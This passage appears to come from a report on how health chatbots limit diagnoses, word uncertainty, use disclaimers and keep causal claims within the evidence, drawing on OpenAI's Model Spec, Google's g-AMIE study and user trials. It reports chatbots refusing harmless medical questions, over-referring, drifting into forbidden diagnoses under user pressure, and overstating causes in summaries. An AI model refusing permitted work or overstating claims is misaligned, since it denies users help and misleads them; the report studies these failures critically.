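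The Spec has an example similar to the cough question, in which a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marks "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) as a violation. The approved reply first notes that dizziness has many possible causes, then describes dizziness on standing as "typically the result of" the same condition. It then lists common causes of the condition, including certain medicines, and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

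The rule therefore allows a chatbot to name a leading explanation, provided it doesn't present that explanation as the user's definite diagnosis. For the cough, "a dry cough soon after starting an ACE inhibitor is typically a side effect" would probably pass. But "typically" is justified only if the tablet is usually the cause, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check that. The approved reply also mentions medicines as a cause without asking which ones the user takes, so a chatbot that followed it closely could still answer too early.

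OpenAI treats some over-cautious replies as violations too. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the approved reply asks for the name on the label. Replying "I can't answer that" and guessing that it looks like ibuprofen are both violations. The default for mental health is stricter, and the model should avoid diagnosing or recommending specific treatments.

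The rule on medical advice is a default that developers, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models, can explicitly override. A buyer therefore can't infer how a symptom-checking app behaves from a test of ChatGPT, even if both use the same model. The rule on expressing uncertainty is weaker, and cues in the conversation or the user's history can override it. A user who has often asked for short, direct answers might get a reply about the cough without the hedge.

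OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a question, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like the abstention scoring described earlier, this ranking places no answer above a wrong one. But deciding when a model should answer also requires knowing how much better each outcome is than the next.

Suppose a maker gives the five outcomes 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, and the chance that a diagnosis is right is p. The expected scores are:

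- flat answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- hedged answer: 0.8p − (1 − p) = 1.8p − 1
- no answer: 0

A hedged answer is better than silence when p is above 56%, and a flat answer is better than a hedged one when p is above 91%. If there is a 70% chance that the tablet is causing the cough, the chatbot should say "probably". If a wrong flat answer could lead to heart failure being missed, and the maker raises the penalty for it from 3 points to 9, the cut-off for a flat answer rises to 98%. Products with quite different thresholds could all be consistent with OpenAI's ranking, so a buyer should ask which thresholds the maker uses and how it estimates p.

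OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five broad values, including honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes following professional norms. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority essentially unchanged.

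That continuity is a reason to expect similar behaviour, but some health rules may have been reworded. Anyone relying on the medical advice rule should check the current version. OpenAI acknowledged with both versions that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so even an exact quotation describes only intended behaviour.

Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A rule against flat diagnoses is easier to test than an appeal to good character, because a tester can mark "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough" as a breach. An appeal to character may cover cases that no rule anticipated, but someone has to judge whether the reply showed good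 character. With either approach, a buyer needs the maker's specific instructions for health questions as well as its general principles.

### Health modes and search summaries

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, it described the feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The feature offered help with understanding test results, preparing for appointments and following patterns over time. Health has its own space within ChatGPT, where users can connect medical records and apps. If someone starts a health conversation elsewhere, the chatbot suggests moving it there.

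A suggestion leaves the choice to the user, and OpenAI presented it mainly as a way to get extra privacy. In the January design, ordinary chats also could not draw on files or memories stored in Health. If the user with the cough had connected their records but asked the question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT could not have used those records to check when they started the tablet or whether they had asthma. A diagnostic limit that applies only in a health mode also fails to protect people who never enter it.

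OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to a small group of early users, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It began opening the feature to US users in July, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported a further expansion in November. Wider access reduces the gap in coverage, but a buyer still needs to test the same message inside and outside Health. Users can also add custom instructions in Health to avoid sensitive topics or change how ChatGPT frames its replies. A tester should check that an instruction such as "don't worry me with warnings" doesn't remove the advice about a swollen tongue.

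The stated purpose limits what OpenAI promises, but it doesn't block any replies. In the triage test described earlier, ChatGPT Health chose a level of care for every patient, which may or may not fit that purpose, depending on what counts as diagnosis. The section on medical devices covers whether stating such a purpose keeps a product outside device law.

Specialised health systems aren't necessarily safe either. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a *Nature* study in which Google's health agent did better than Gemini, the company's general model, on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

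Makers can also set different limits for different audiences. OpenAI sells a separate product to healthcare organisations, and its *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertises improved clinical answers and agents that work across healthcare software. A clinician can judge a detailed differential diagnosis that might mislead a patient. Separate limits work only if the maker checks who its customers are and the clinic keeps patients from using the tool.

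Google used a blunter limit in January 2026, when it withdrew AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, for some medical searches. Users lose less from this than from a chatbot's refusal, because the ordinary links remain on the page. But a limit tied to particular searches can miss the same question worded differently. It also tends to come after someone has noticed a bad answer, so it does little for rare questions whose bad answers nobody has reported.

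Health charities want standards that would apply to every company. In November, Liver UK (2026) joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK, the British Heart Foundation and others in asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information. They want answers to rest on trusted UK sources, and they want someone to monitor the effects on patient safety and health inequalities. Good sources would improve a chatbot's general statements about ACE inhibitors, but they wouldn't establish what caused one user's cough.

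### Instructions and mandatory questions

System instructions are text that the maker places before the conversation, such as "Do not diagnose. Always give advice on urgency." They take little work to add, and they let a hospital and a fitness app set different limits on the same model. Their weakness is that a worried user's repeated requests also influence the model's answers. Google's researchers, in the study described below, considered instructions alone an insufficient safeguard because a model tuned to be helpful may follow the user's requests instead.

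Mandatory questions can be a much firmer safeguard, because ordinary software can enforce them. The maker writes a short list for each common complaint, and the program withholds any diagnosis until the user has answered every question. For the cough, the list might cover when it started, recent colds, fever, breathlessness, swelling, asthma and other medicines. The program can check that every question was answered, but not that the answers are correct.

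OpenAI's October 2025 Spec instead says the model should usually attempt an answer and ask its questions alongside it, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear. That is sensible for a question about restaurants, but a premature answer about the cough may be the only one the user reads. However, making users answer seven questions before they get any help would drive some away. It would be better to give the emergency warning and ask the questions in the first message, holding back only the diagnosis.

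### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a system that combines instructions, a second model and approval by a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called g-AMIE. It is a version of AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for medical consultations, that takes a patient's history but leaves individual advice to a doctor. The paper defines individual advice as a diagnosis tailored to the patient or a tailored recommendation, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a change of lifestyle.

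The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, conducts the conversation in three phases. It first takes a general history. Once it has enough information, it drafts a differential diagnosis that the patient doesn't see, and asks questions to tell the candidates apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks them to correct any mistakes and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. With the cough, g-AMIE could list the tablet as a possible cause in the second phase and ask about timing and colds without telling the patient that the tablet might be to blame.

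A second model, the guardrail agent, checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it revises the reply, up to three times per turn to avoid long delays. After the conversation, another component writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The supervising doctor reads these beside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor does not have to watch the conversation live.

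The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 text consultations with actors playing patients. The same actor repeated each scenario with two comparison groups of US clinicians who had to follow the same rules. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. More experienced primary care doctors supervised all three groups without knowing which consultations came from the AI. Independent doctors then rated the results, and a language model scored the diagnoses against the correct answers.

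| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the draft message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters favoured the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE still collected useful information under the strict limit. It asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners wanted clinicians to ask about, compared with 40% and 52% in the two human groups. It missed more than a third of them, and the guardrail agent could not have added the missing questions because its job was to remove advice from replies.

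Although every reply passed through the guardrail agent, g-AMIE gave individual advice in 6 of the 60 consultations (10%). That rate compares well with the early-career doctors', but it is too high for a product whose makers promise that it will never give such advice. The comparison didn't include g-AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it can't show how much the agent contributed.

A doctor's approval wasn't a complete safeguard either. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Raters approved of the supervisor's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and when they disapproved, it was often because they thought the doctor had edited the notes badly. Signing off a draft makes someone accountable for it, but the study gives no reason to assume that a sign-off makes the diagnosis more accurate.

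Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, so if a consultation takes ten minutes, a review would take about six. The saving is an estimate because the consultation times come from an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human groups, probably because its notes were wordier. The saving is useful to a clinic that would have seen these patients anyway, but for a public chatbot that currently operates without doctors, review would add those six minutes of a doctor's time to each case.

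Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce existing practice and probably understates what clinicians can do. Doctors don't normally withhold their opinion while taking a history, and the patients were played by actors, whose symptoms couldn't get worse while they waited. In a later Google study, the chatbot took histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop one for any of the preset safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). That study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Supervising conversations live also loses most of the time that reviewing them later would save.

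Read literally, the design's definition of advice would cover telling a particular patient to go to an emergency department, since that is a tailored referral. But a patient whose tongue is swelling can't wait for a doctor to open a file. Anyone copying the design should add an explicit exception that lets emergency advice go out at once, and test that the guardrail agent doesn't remove that advice.

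### Signs of a failing limit

Refusal of harmless questions is the easiest failure to find. A chatbot that is not allowed to diagnose should still explain what an ACE inhibitor is, define a word in a leaflet and help the user write a message to their doctor about the cough. A tester can collect 100 such requests and run them with the limit off and then with it on. If refusals rise from 1 to 15 with it on, the limit is blocking much more than diagnoses. The usual cause would be a filter that reacts to medical words instead of claims about the user. The tester should also look for replies that surround one useful sentence with warnings, a problem the next section discusses.

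Drift into diagnosis takes longer to find because each reply is another chance to break the rule. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing a forbidden diagnosis, the chance of at least one in 20 replies is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A second model that catches 90% of these diagnoses would reduce that chance to about 4%. But if it also blocks 1% of harmless replies, it will block at least one harmless reply in 18% of 20-reply conversations. These figures hold only if the replies are independent. The risk probably rises when a user keeps pressing for a diagnosis, so a test of single messages will understate it.

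The tester should therefore script a user who keeps pressing for a diagnosis. After the chatbot declines to diagnose the cough, the user might ask for its best guess, explain that the doctor is away, and finally ask, "So it's the tablet, then?" If the chatbot answers "Yes", it has made both a diagnostic and a causal claim. A checking model given only that reply can't detect either claim, so it needs the earlier messages too. The tester should also check whether the chatbot stops advising the user to seek care as the conversation goes on. The Florida pastor suing OpenAI alleges that this happened to him.

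A stated limit that the product doesn't keep is worse than an openly loose one, because buyers and users may drop their own precautions. A buyer can check for this by turning every promise in the maker's policies, help pages and advertisements into a test. If the maker promises no diagnoses, clinicians can read a few hundred replies to symptom questions and count those that tell the user they have a particular condition, even if the reply is hedged. The maker and the buyer need to agree beforehand whether "this is typically a side effect" counts. It probably wouldn't under OpenAI's dizziness example, but it might under Google's definition of individual advice. If the count is well above zero, the maker can add a stronger check or withdraw the promise, but rewording the policy alone wouldn't change the replies users get.

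## Disclaimers and expressions of uncertainty

A developer can let a chatbot give a diagnosis with a warning instead of withholding the diagnosis. Warnings are very easy to add, but "disclaimer" can refer to several kinds of warning with different purposes.

### Disclaimers, referrals and hedges

| Warning | Wording for the cough | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice." | Nothing about the cough |
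| Referral | "Speak to your prescriber or pharmacist this week." | Where to go and how soon |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure the tablet is the cause, because a cold could also explain this." | Which claim is doubtful, and why |

A disclaimer describes the system and applies equally to good and bad replies, so it can't help the user tell them apart. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) gave each model ten eye problems five times. They judged 38% of DeepSeek R1's answers potentially harmful, and its disclaimers had little relation to which problems drew those answers.

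A referral to a doctor is a form of triage, and it can be right even when the accompanying diagnosis is wrong. But it doesn't make the diagnosis more tentative. "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough. Talk to your doctor" still states the diagnosis as fact. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise holds that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.

Only a hedge can correct overconfidence, because only a hedge changes how confident the reply sounds about a particular claim. But a hedge can also express too much doubt. If someone's cough stopped when they quit taking a tablet and came back when they took it again, "I'm not sure" understates the evidence that the tablet caused the cough.

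### How often chatbots give warnings

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) counted disclaimers in replies from models released between 2022 and 2025. The study used 500 written questions based on common online searches, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. It also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model received every item three times. The researchers counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and not advice to see a doctor.

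Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text replies from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. Replies from GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 contained none.

The 2022 baseline is weak because GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from that year, and about 60% of its disclaimers came from the mental health questions. It added disclaimers to only 0.3% of its answers on medication safety. If the message about the cough counts as a medication question, even this model, the oldest, would almost never have added one.

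The image results are harder to trust. The paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The simple average of the four models' rates is about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues found almost no disclaimers in replies from late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, but other researchers have found far more. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them, under a similar definition, in 96.9% of GPT-4o's replies about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in every text reply about low back pain from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in none of their replies about images. The rate seems to depend heavily on the prompt, so a buyer has to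 measure it on the product in question. Sharma and colleagues also reached the models through their programming interfaces, so their results exclude any permanent on-screen notice, such as "AI can make mistakes".

Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, reports more reassuring results. The study covers 908 replies from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 to 227 real patient messages, which a doctor and a psychologist had sorted by urgency. GPT-4o graded each reply by its strongest warning, on a scale that ran from no warning, through a general disclaimer and advice to see a doctor if symptoms got worse, to a plain referral and then an urgent one. In 97% of replies, the model advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms continued. All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent messages.

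The two studies agree better than their headlines suggest, because one counted disclaimers and the other mostly counted referrals. Grok 3, which was in both, gave no disclaimers in the first study but gave a plain or urgent referral in 89% of its replies in the second. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec allows either kind of warning, so a model could follow it without mentioning that it isn't a doctor. Reis graded replies that contained both by their referral, so the results can't show how many replies also contained a disclaimer.

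Sharma and colleagues want AI makers to include a disclaimer in every medical reply and adapt it to how serious the case is. The case for requiring disclaimers depends on whether they work, but the study measured only whether they were present.

### What disclaimers change

In an early experiment, reported in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) gave people medical problems to put to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, choosing problems that had previously drawn harmful advice. Some answers, selected at random, came with a message not to act on them without first talking to a physician. According to Reis, people who heard the message were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. But because the message also referred people to a physician, the result is weaker support for disclaimers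 that don't, such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor".

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller warning on 500 US adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" under some sample health chats. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a bad reply. Some got cards about AI in general and others about health. Half of the card designs also explained why language models make such errors.

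The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. The explanations of how errors arise made no clear difference. The cards also shifted people's preference from chatbots towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

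The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence rating was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be chance. People who did better on a short test of AI knowledge gained confidence from the cards, while people who disliked analytical thinking lost some. A general warning can therefore make users warier without helping them decide whether to believe a particular answer about a cough.

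The trial can't show whether the warning "AI can make mistakes" has any effect, because every group received a warning. It also measured opinions, and people who report less trust may still follow the advice.

Making the disclaimer more prominent may not help much either. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and placement made no significant difference. The measure is doubtful, though, because texts with no disclaimer still scored 3.12 out of 5, while the bold version scored only 3.40. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study is too small to show how common this reaction is, but it is worth looking for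 in larger trials.

Labelling answers as AI-generated is another weak defence. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, reports three experiments with about 100 people each. The experiments compared doctors' answers to patients' questions on an online medical service with answers from GPT-3, which four physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy. In the second experiment, participants didn't know who had written each answer. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors'. They were about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the doctors' advice.

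In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI help, regardless of the true source. The labels generally had little effect. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but labelling inaccurate answers as AI-generated did not make people noticeably more suspicious of them.

GPT-3 is now very old, and "low accuracy" included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe". Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have made the AI answers look better. Still, participants had no way to judge accuracy, and newer models write at least as fluently as GPT-3.

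### What hedges and percentages change

People do respond to hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
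| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People responded to "most likely" almost as they did to "I'm sure", although "most likely" leaves much more room for error. With "pretty sure", they split nearly in half between accepting the answer and looking elsewhere. Developers can't assume that users will read a phrase as intended.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges help people recognise wrong answers. The 301 participants read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.6). The models' internal probabilities separated them better (0.75 to 0.78).

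The researchers then had the models begin explanations of three different lengths with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at spotting errors. This is a reason to distrust a long, fluent account of why the tablet must be causing the cough.

To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually didn't have a better one. A user with a cough who doubts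 the chatbot may be better off, because they can ask a pharmacist.

Matching hedges to the answers most likely to be wrong matters more than the amount of hedging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot explains a cough correctly for 70 of 100 users, and that everyone disregards hedged answers. If it adds "I'm not sure" to every reply, users avoid 30 wrong explanations but lose 70 right ones. If it hedges only 40 replies, 25 of them wrong, users avoid 25 wrong explanations and lose 15 right ones.

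In a 2023 experiment, 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions with an AI that was right half the time. Hedging helped even though the hedges were not well matched to the AI's errors. Participants got 73% right when the AI began half of its answers with "I'm not sure, but", compared with 64% when it never hedged. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but", produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. People with no AI got 74% right, so the first-person hedge did little more than undo the harm of an unreliable assistant.

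Percentages have worked less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used the same general method with 192 people and eight medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word, shown by shading.

None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants got 66% right with no display, 62% with a figure for the whole answer, and 65% with either of the finer displays. Shading the words made participants agree with the AI 73% of the time instead of 67%. Figures for each step made participants check the AI's answers less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and did fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that the step-by-step figures may have seemed like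 enough of a check.

These results are consistent with the ones for matched wording, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kinds of estimates that current methods produce, which are often too high even when the answer is wrong. Showing people a poor estimate in more detail doesn't make it more accurate. Showing users ChatGPT Health's stated confidence would be just as unhelpful, because it was almost as high for wrong triage answers as for right ones.

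### Three ways a warning can fail

The most familiar problem with disclaimers is repetition. People tend to stop noticing a warning that appears every time, such as "consult a healthcare professional" at the end of every chatbot reply. Reis shows how indiscriminate referrals can be. GPT-4o gave a plain or urgent referral to at least 52 of the 77 people with low-urgency problems, for whom online advice would have been enough at first. Someone who has seen that advice in answers about dandruff has little reason to take it seriously when they ask about breathlessness.

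There is little direct evidence that chatbot users stop noticing warnings. Todkar suggests this as an explanation, but each participant saw only about ten texts in one sitting. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow users for weeks and check whether they still remember and act on the warning.

A second failure is more dangerous, because cautious wording can hide an urgent message. Consider this reply to someone whose lips have begun to swell:

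> "Coughs can have many causes, and I can't diagnose you. Some people taking ACE inhibitors may have side effects, which in some cases could include swelling. You may want to discuss this with a healthcare professional."

The reply doesn't tell the user to call an ambulance, which is the one thing they need to know. Every sentence in it is accurate, and it contains a disclaimer, a referral and several hedges, so a tester who counted warnings would give it full marks.

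Something similar happened in the replies that Reis collected. GPT-4o gave only 23 urgent referrals, 2 of them to people with low-urgency problems, so at least 19 of the 40 people with high-urgency problems got none. Nearly all of them did get a plain referral, much like the advice given to people with minor problems. The exact number is uncertain because the high-urgency group included people who needed prompt rather than immediate care, and because GPT-4o's grades agreed only moderately with doctors'.

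The third failure is the vague "may". "Your tablet may be causing the cough" is true whether the chance is 5% or 70%, so users can read it as "probably" if they already suspect the tablet, or as "probably not" if they want to keep taking it. How people read a bare "may" from a chatbot is an open question. The 4% figure in the table above doesn't settle it, because the phrase it refers to combines "maybe" with "I'm not sure". But if people treat "most likely" almost like "I'm sure", a chatbot's maker shouldn't expect them to interpret "may" correctly without help.

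### Wording that the evidence supports

A better reply to the original message about the cough could read:

> If your face, lips or tongue are swelling, or you're struggling to breathe, call an ambulance now. Otherwise, keep taking the tablet and speak to your prescriber or pharmacist this week. ACE inhibitors cause a dry cough in some people, but I'm not sure they're causing yours. If it began before your first tablet, the tablet didn't start it. When did it begin, and have you had a cold?

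Only the claim that the tablet caused this user's cough is uncertain. The general statement about ACE inhibitors doesn't need a hedge, and adding one would make the real doubt harder to see. "I'm not sure" also has better experimental support than an impersonal phrase such as "it's unclear". The chatbot should use that phrase only when the evidence is weak, which requires a confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones.

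The reply also tells the user what would change the answer, which gives them something to check that "AI can make mistakes" does not. The evidence for including this information is indirect. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. Their own cards, which mainly described risks, left people no surer about when to use a chatbot. A trial could compare the reply above with one that ends at "I'm not sure that's what is causing yours" and count how many people go on to mention when the cough began.

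Urgent advice should come first, in short imperative sentences without hedges such as "you may wish to consider". A condition such as "if your tongue is swelling" is not a hedge, because the advice that follows it is certain. The chatbot can express uncertainty about the cause and still give firm advice about what to do, as it did in the heart attack case described earlier.

A conversational AI should leave out percentages until its maker has checked them against outcomes for similar users. Even then, the maker should test a sentence such as "in about 7 of 10 people with your answers, the tablet turns out to be the cause" with lay readers, because a number can discourage them from checking the claim.

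Some state laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, so its maker may need to include a disclaimer. Stating it once, clearly, at the start of a conversation leaves more room in each reply for warnings specific to the user's symptoms. Testers should score those replies by asking lay readers what they think is wrong with the user and what they would do next, instead of counting warnings.

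## Keeping causal claims within the evidence

In the reply recommended in the previous section, the chatbot says without hedging that ACE inhibitors cause a dry cough in some people, but says it isn't sure that the tablet caused this user's cough. The chatbot's maker has to check these two statements differently. Support for the general claim depends on what kind of study it comes from. Support for the claim about this user depends on how often the drug is the cause when someone taking it coughs, and whether anything about the user makes that more or less likely.

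### Matching the wording to the study

Suppose a survey finds that people who take ACE inhibitors cough more than people who don't. The drug may be the reason, but doctors prescribe it for heart failure, which can also cause a cough. The survey can't show whether the drug or the heart failure caused the extra coughing. In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to assign people to the drug or a placebo, so two large groups should be alike in age, illness and everything else. If many more people cough in the drug group, the drug is the only likely explanation.

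Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, make the same distinction in *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. They write that observational studies can show an association but don't prove a causal link. Animal and laboratory studies may suggest how a product works, but can't establish that it works in people. Customers' experiences are never enough to show that a product works, because a placebo effect or something unrelated may explain them. A chatbot maker could turn these distinctions into wording rules.

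| Best evidence available | Wording to allow | Wording to block |
|---|---|---|
| Several sound randomised trials that agree | "ACE inhibitors cause a dry cough in some people." | "If you take one and you cough, it's the tablet." |
| One small or short trial | "In one eight-week trial, people who took it slept longer." | "It improves sleep." |
| Survey or other observational study | "People who eat more of it have less heart disease, but that may not be the reason." | "It protects your heart." |
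| Animal or laboratory study | "It had this effect in mice, and it may not in people." | "It reduces inflammation." |
| Personal stories | "Some people report this." | "It causes this." |

The rules need exceptions for causal claims established without randomized trials. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, though no researcher has randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. The FTC staff accept good observational evidence when experts in the field do and a trial isn't feasible. A maker could handle such cases with a list of causal statements that clinicians have approved.

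Warnings should require less evidence than promises of benefit. Swelling of the face, lips or tongue (angioedema) is a recognised danger of ACE inhibitors, but trials barely detect it. Na Takuathung, Sakuludomkan and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse Effects of Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme Inhibitors in Humans*, pooled 12 trials and found it in 143 of 16,695 people on the drug and 122 of 16,642 on a placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They note that the reaction is rare and that more than half of cases may appear after a year or more, while the median trial in their review lasted 12 weeks. A filter that allowed causal wording only where trials had found a clear difference would delete the angioedema warning, which is the most important sentence in the reply about the cough.

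A causal claim that rests on a survey still goes beyond the evidence when "may" is added. The FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" too vague to qualify a health claim, and they warn that consumers are likely to take "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. An assistant can say "people who eat more of this food have less heart disease" if that is what the researchers saw, but "this food may protect your heart" suggests a cause nobody has established.

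### Overstatement by press officers and by models

People overstated causes before chatbots existed. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. According to the summary in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 33% of the releases exaggerated a causal claim. When a release exaggerated, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate.

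Under the rules in the table, those figures show a link between exaggerated press releases and exaggerated news but don't establish that one causes the other, since a tempting study might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. The link has held up in other samples, including press releases from leading journals and from Dutch universities. In the British sample, exaggerated releases didn't get more coverage, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that such overstatements later became less common.

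A chatbot that searches the web may retrieve a press release or news story instead of the paper, but models also broaden claims when given the paper itself. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles written by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers and described a whole category of people, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation.

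Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, but in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 46 of DeepSeek's. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

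Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. ChatGPT-4o's count rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A developer therefore can't assume that "be accurate" in the system instructions will keep causal claims within the evidence. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest having the software add an instruction to report results in the past tense.

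These counts are not rates of false causal claims, because they include changes from "was associated" to "is associated", which counted as broadening though neither phrase asserts a cause. Some changes did turn an association into a causal claim. One abstract reported that each healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of diabetes, and ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so a buyer should repeat the test on the current product and count changes from association to cause separately.

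### From a rate in a group to a cause in one person

Good trials establish that ACE inhibitors cause coughs. To judge whether the drug caused one user's cough, a chatbot also needs an estimate of what share of coughs among people taking it would have happened anyway.

Suppose 10% of people cough while taking the drug and 3% of similar people cough without it. Out of every 10 coughs on the drug, about 3 would have happened anyway and 7 are extra:

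excess share = (10% − 3%) ÷ 10% = 70%

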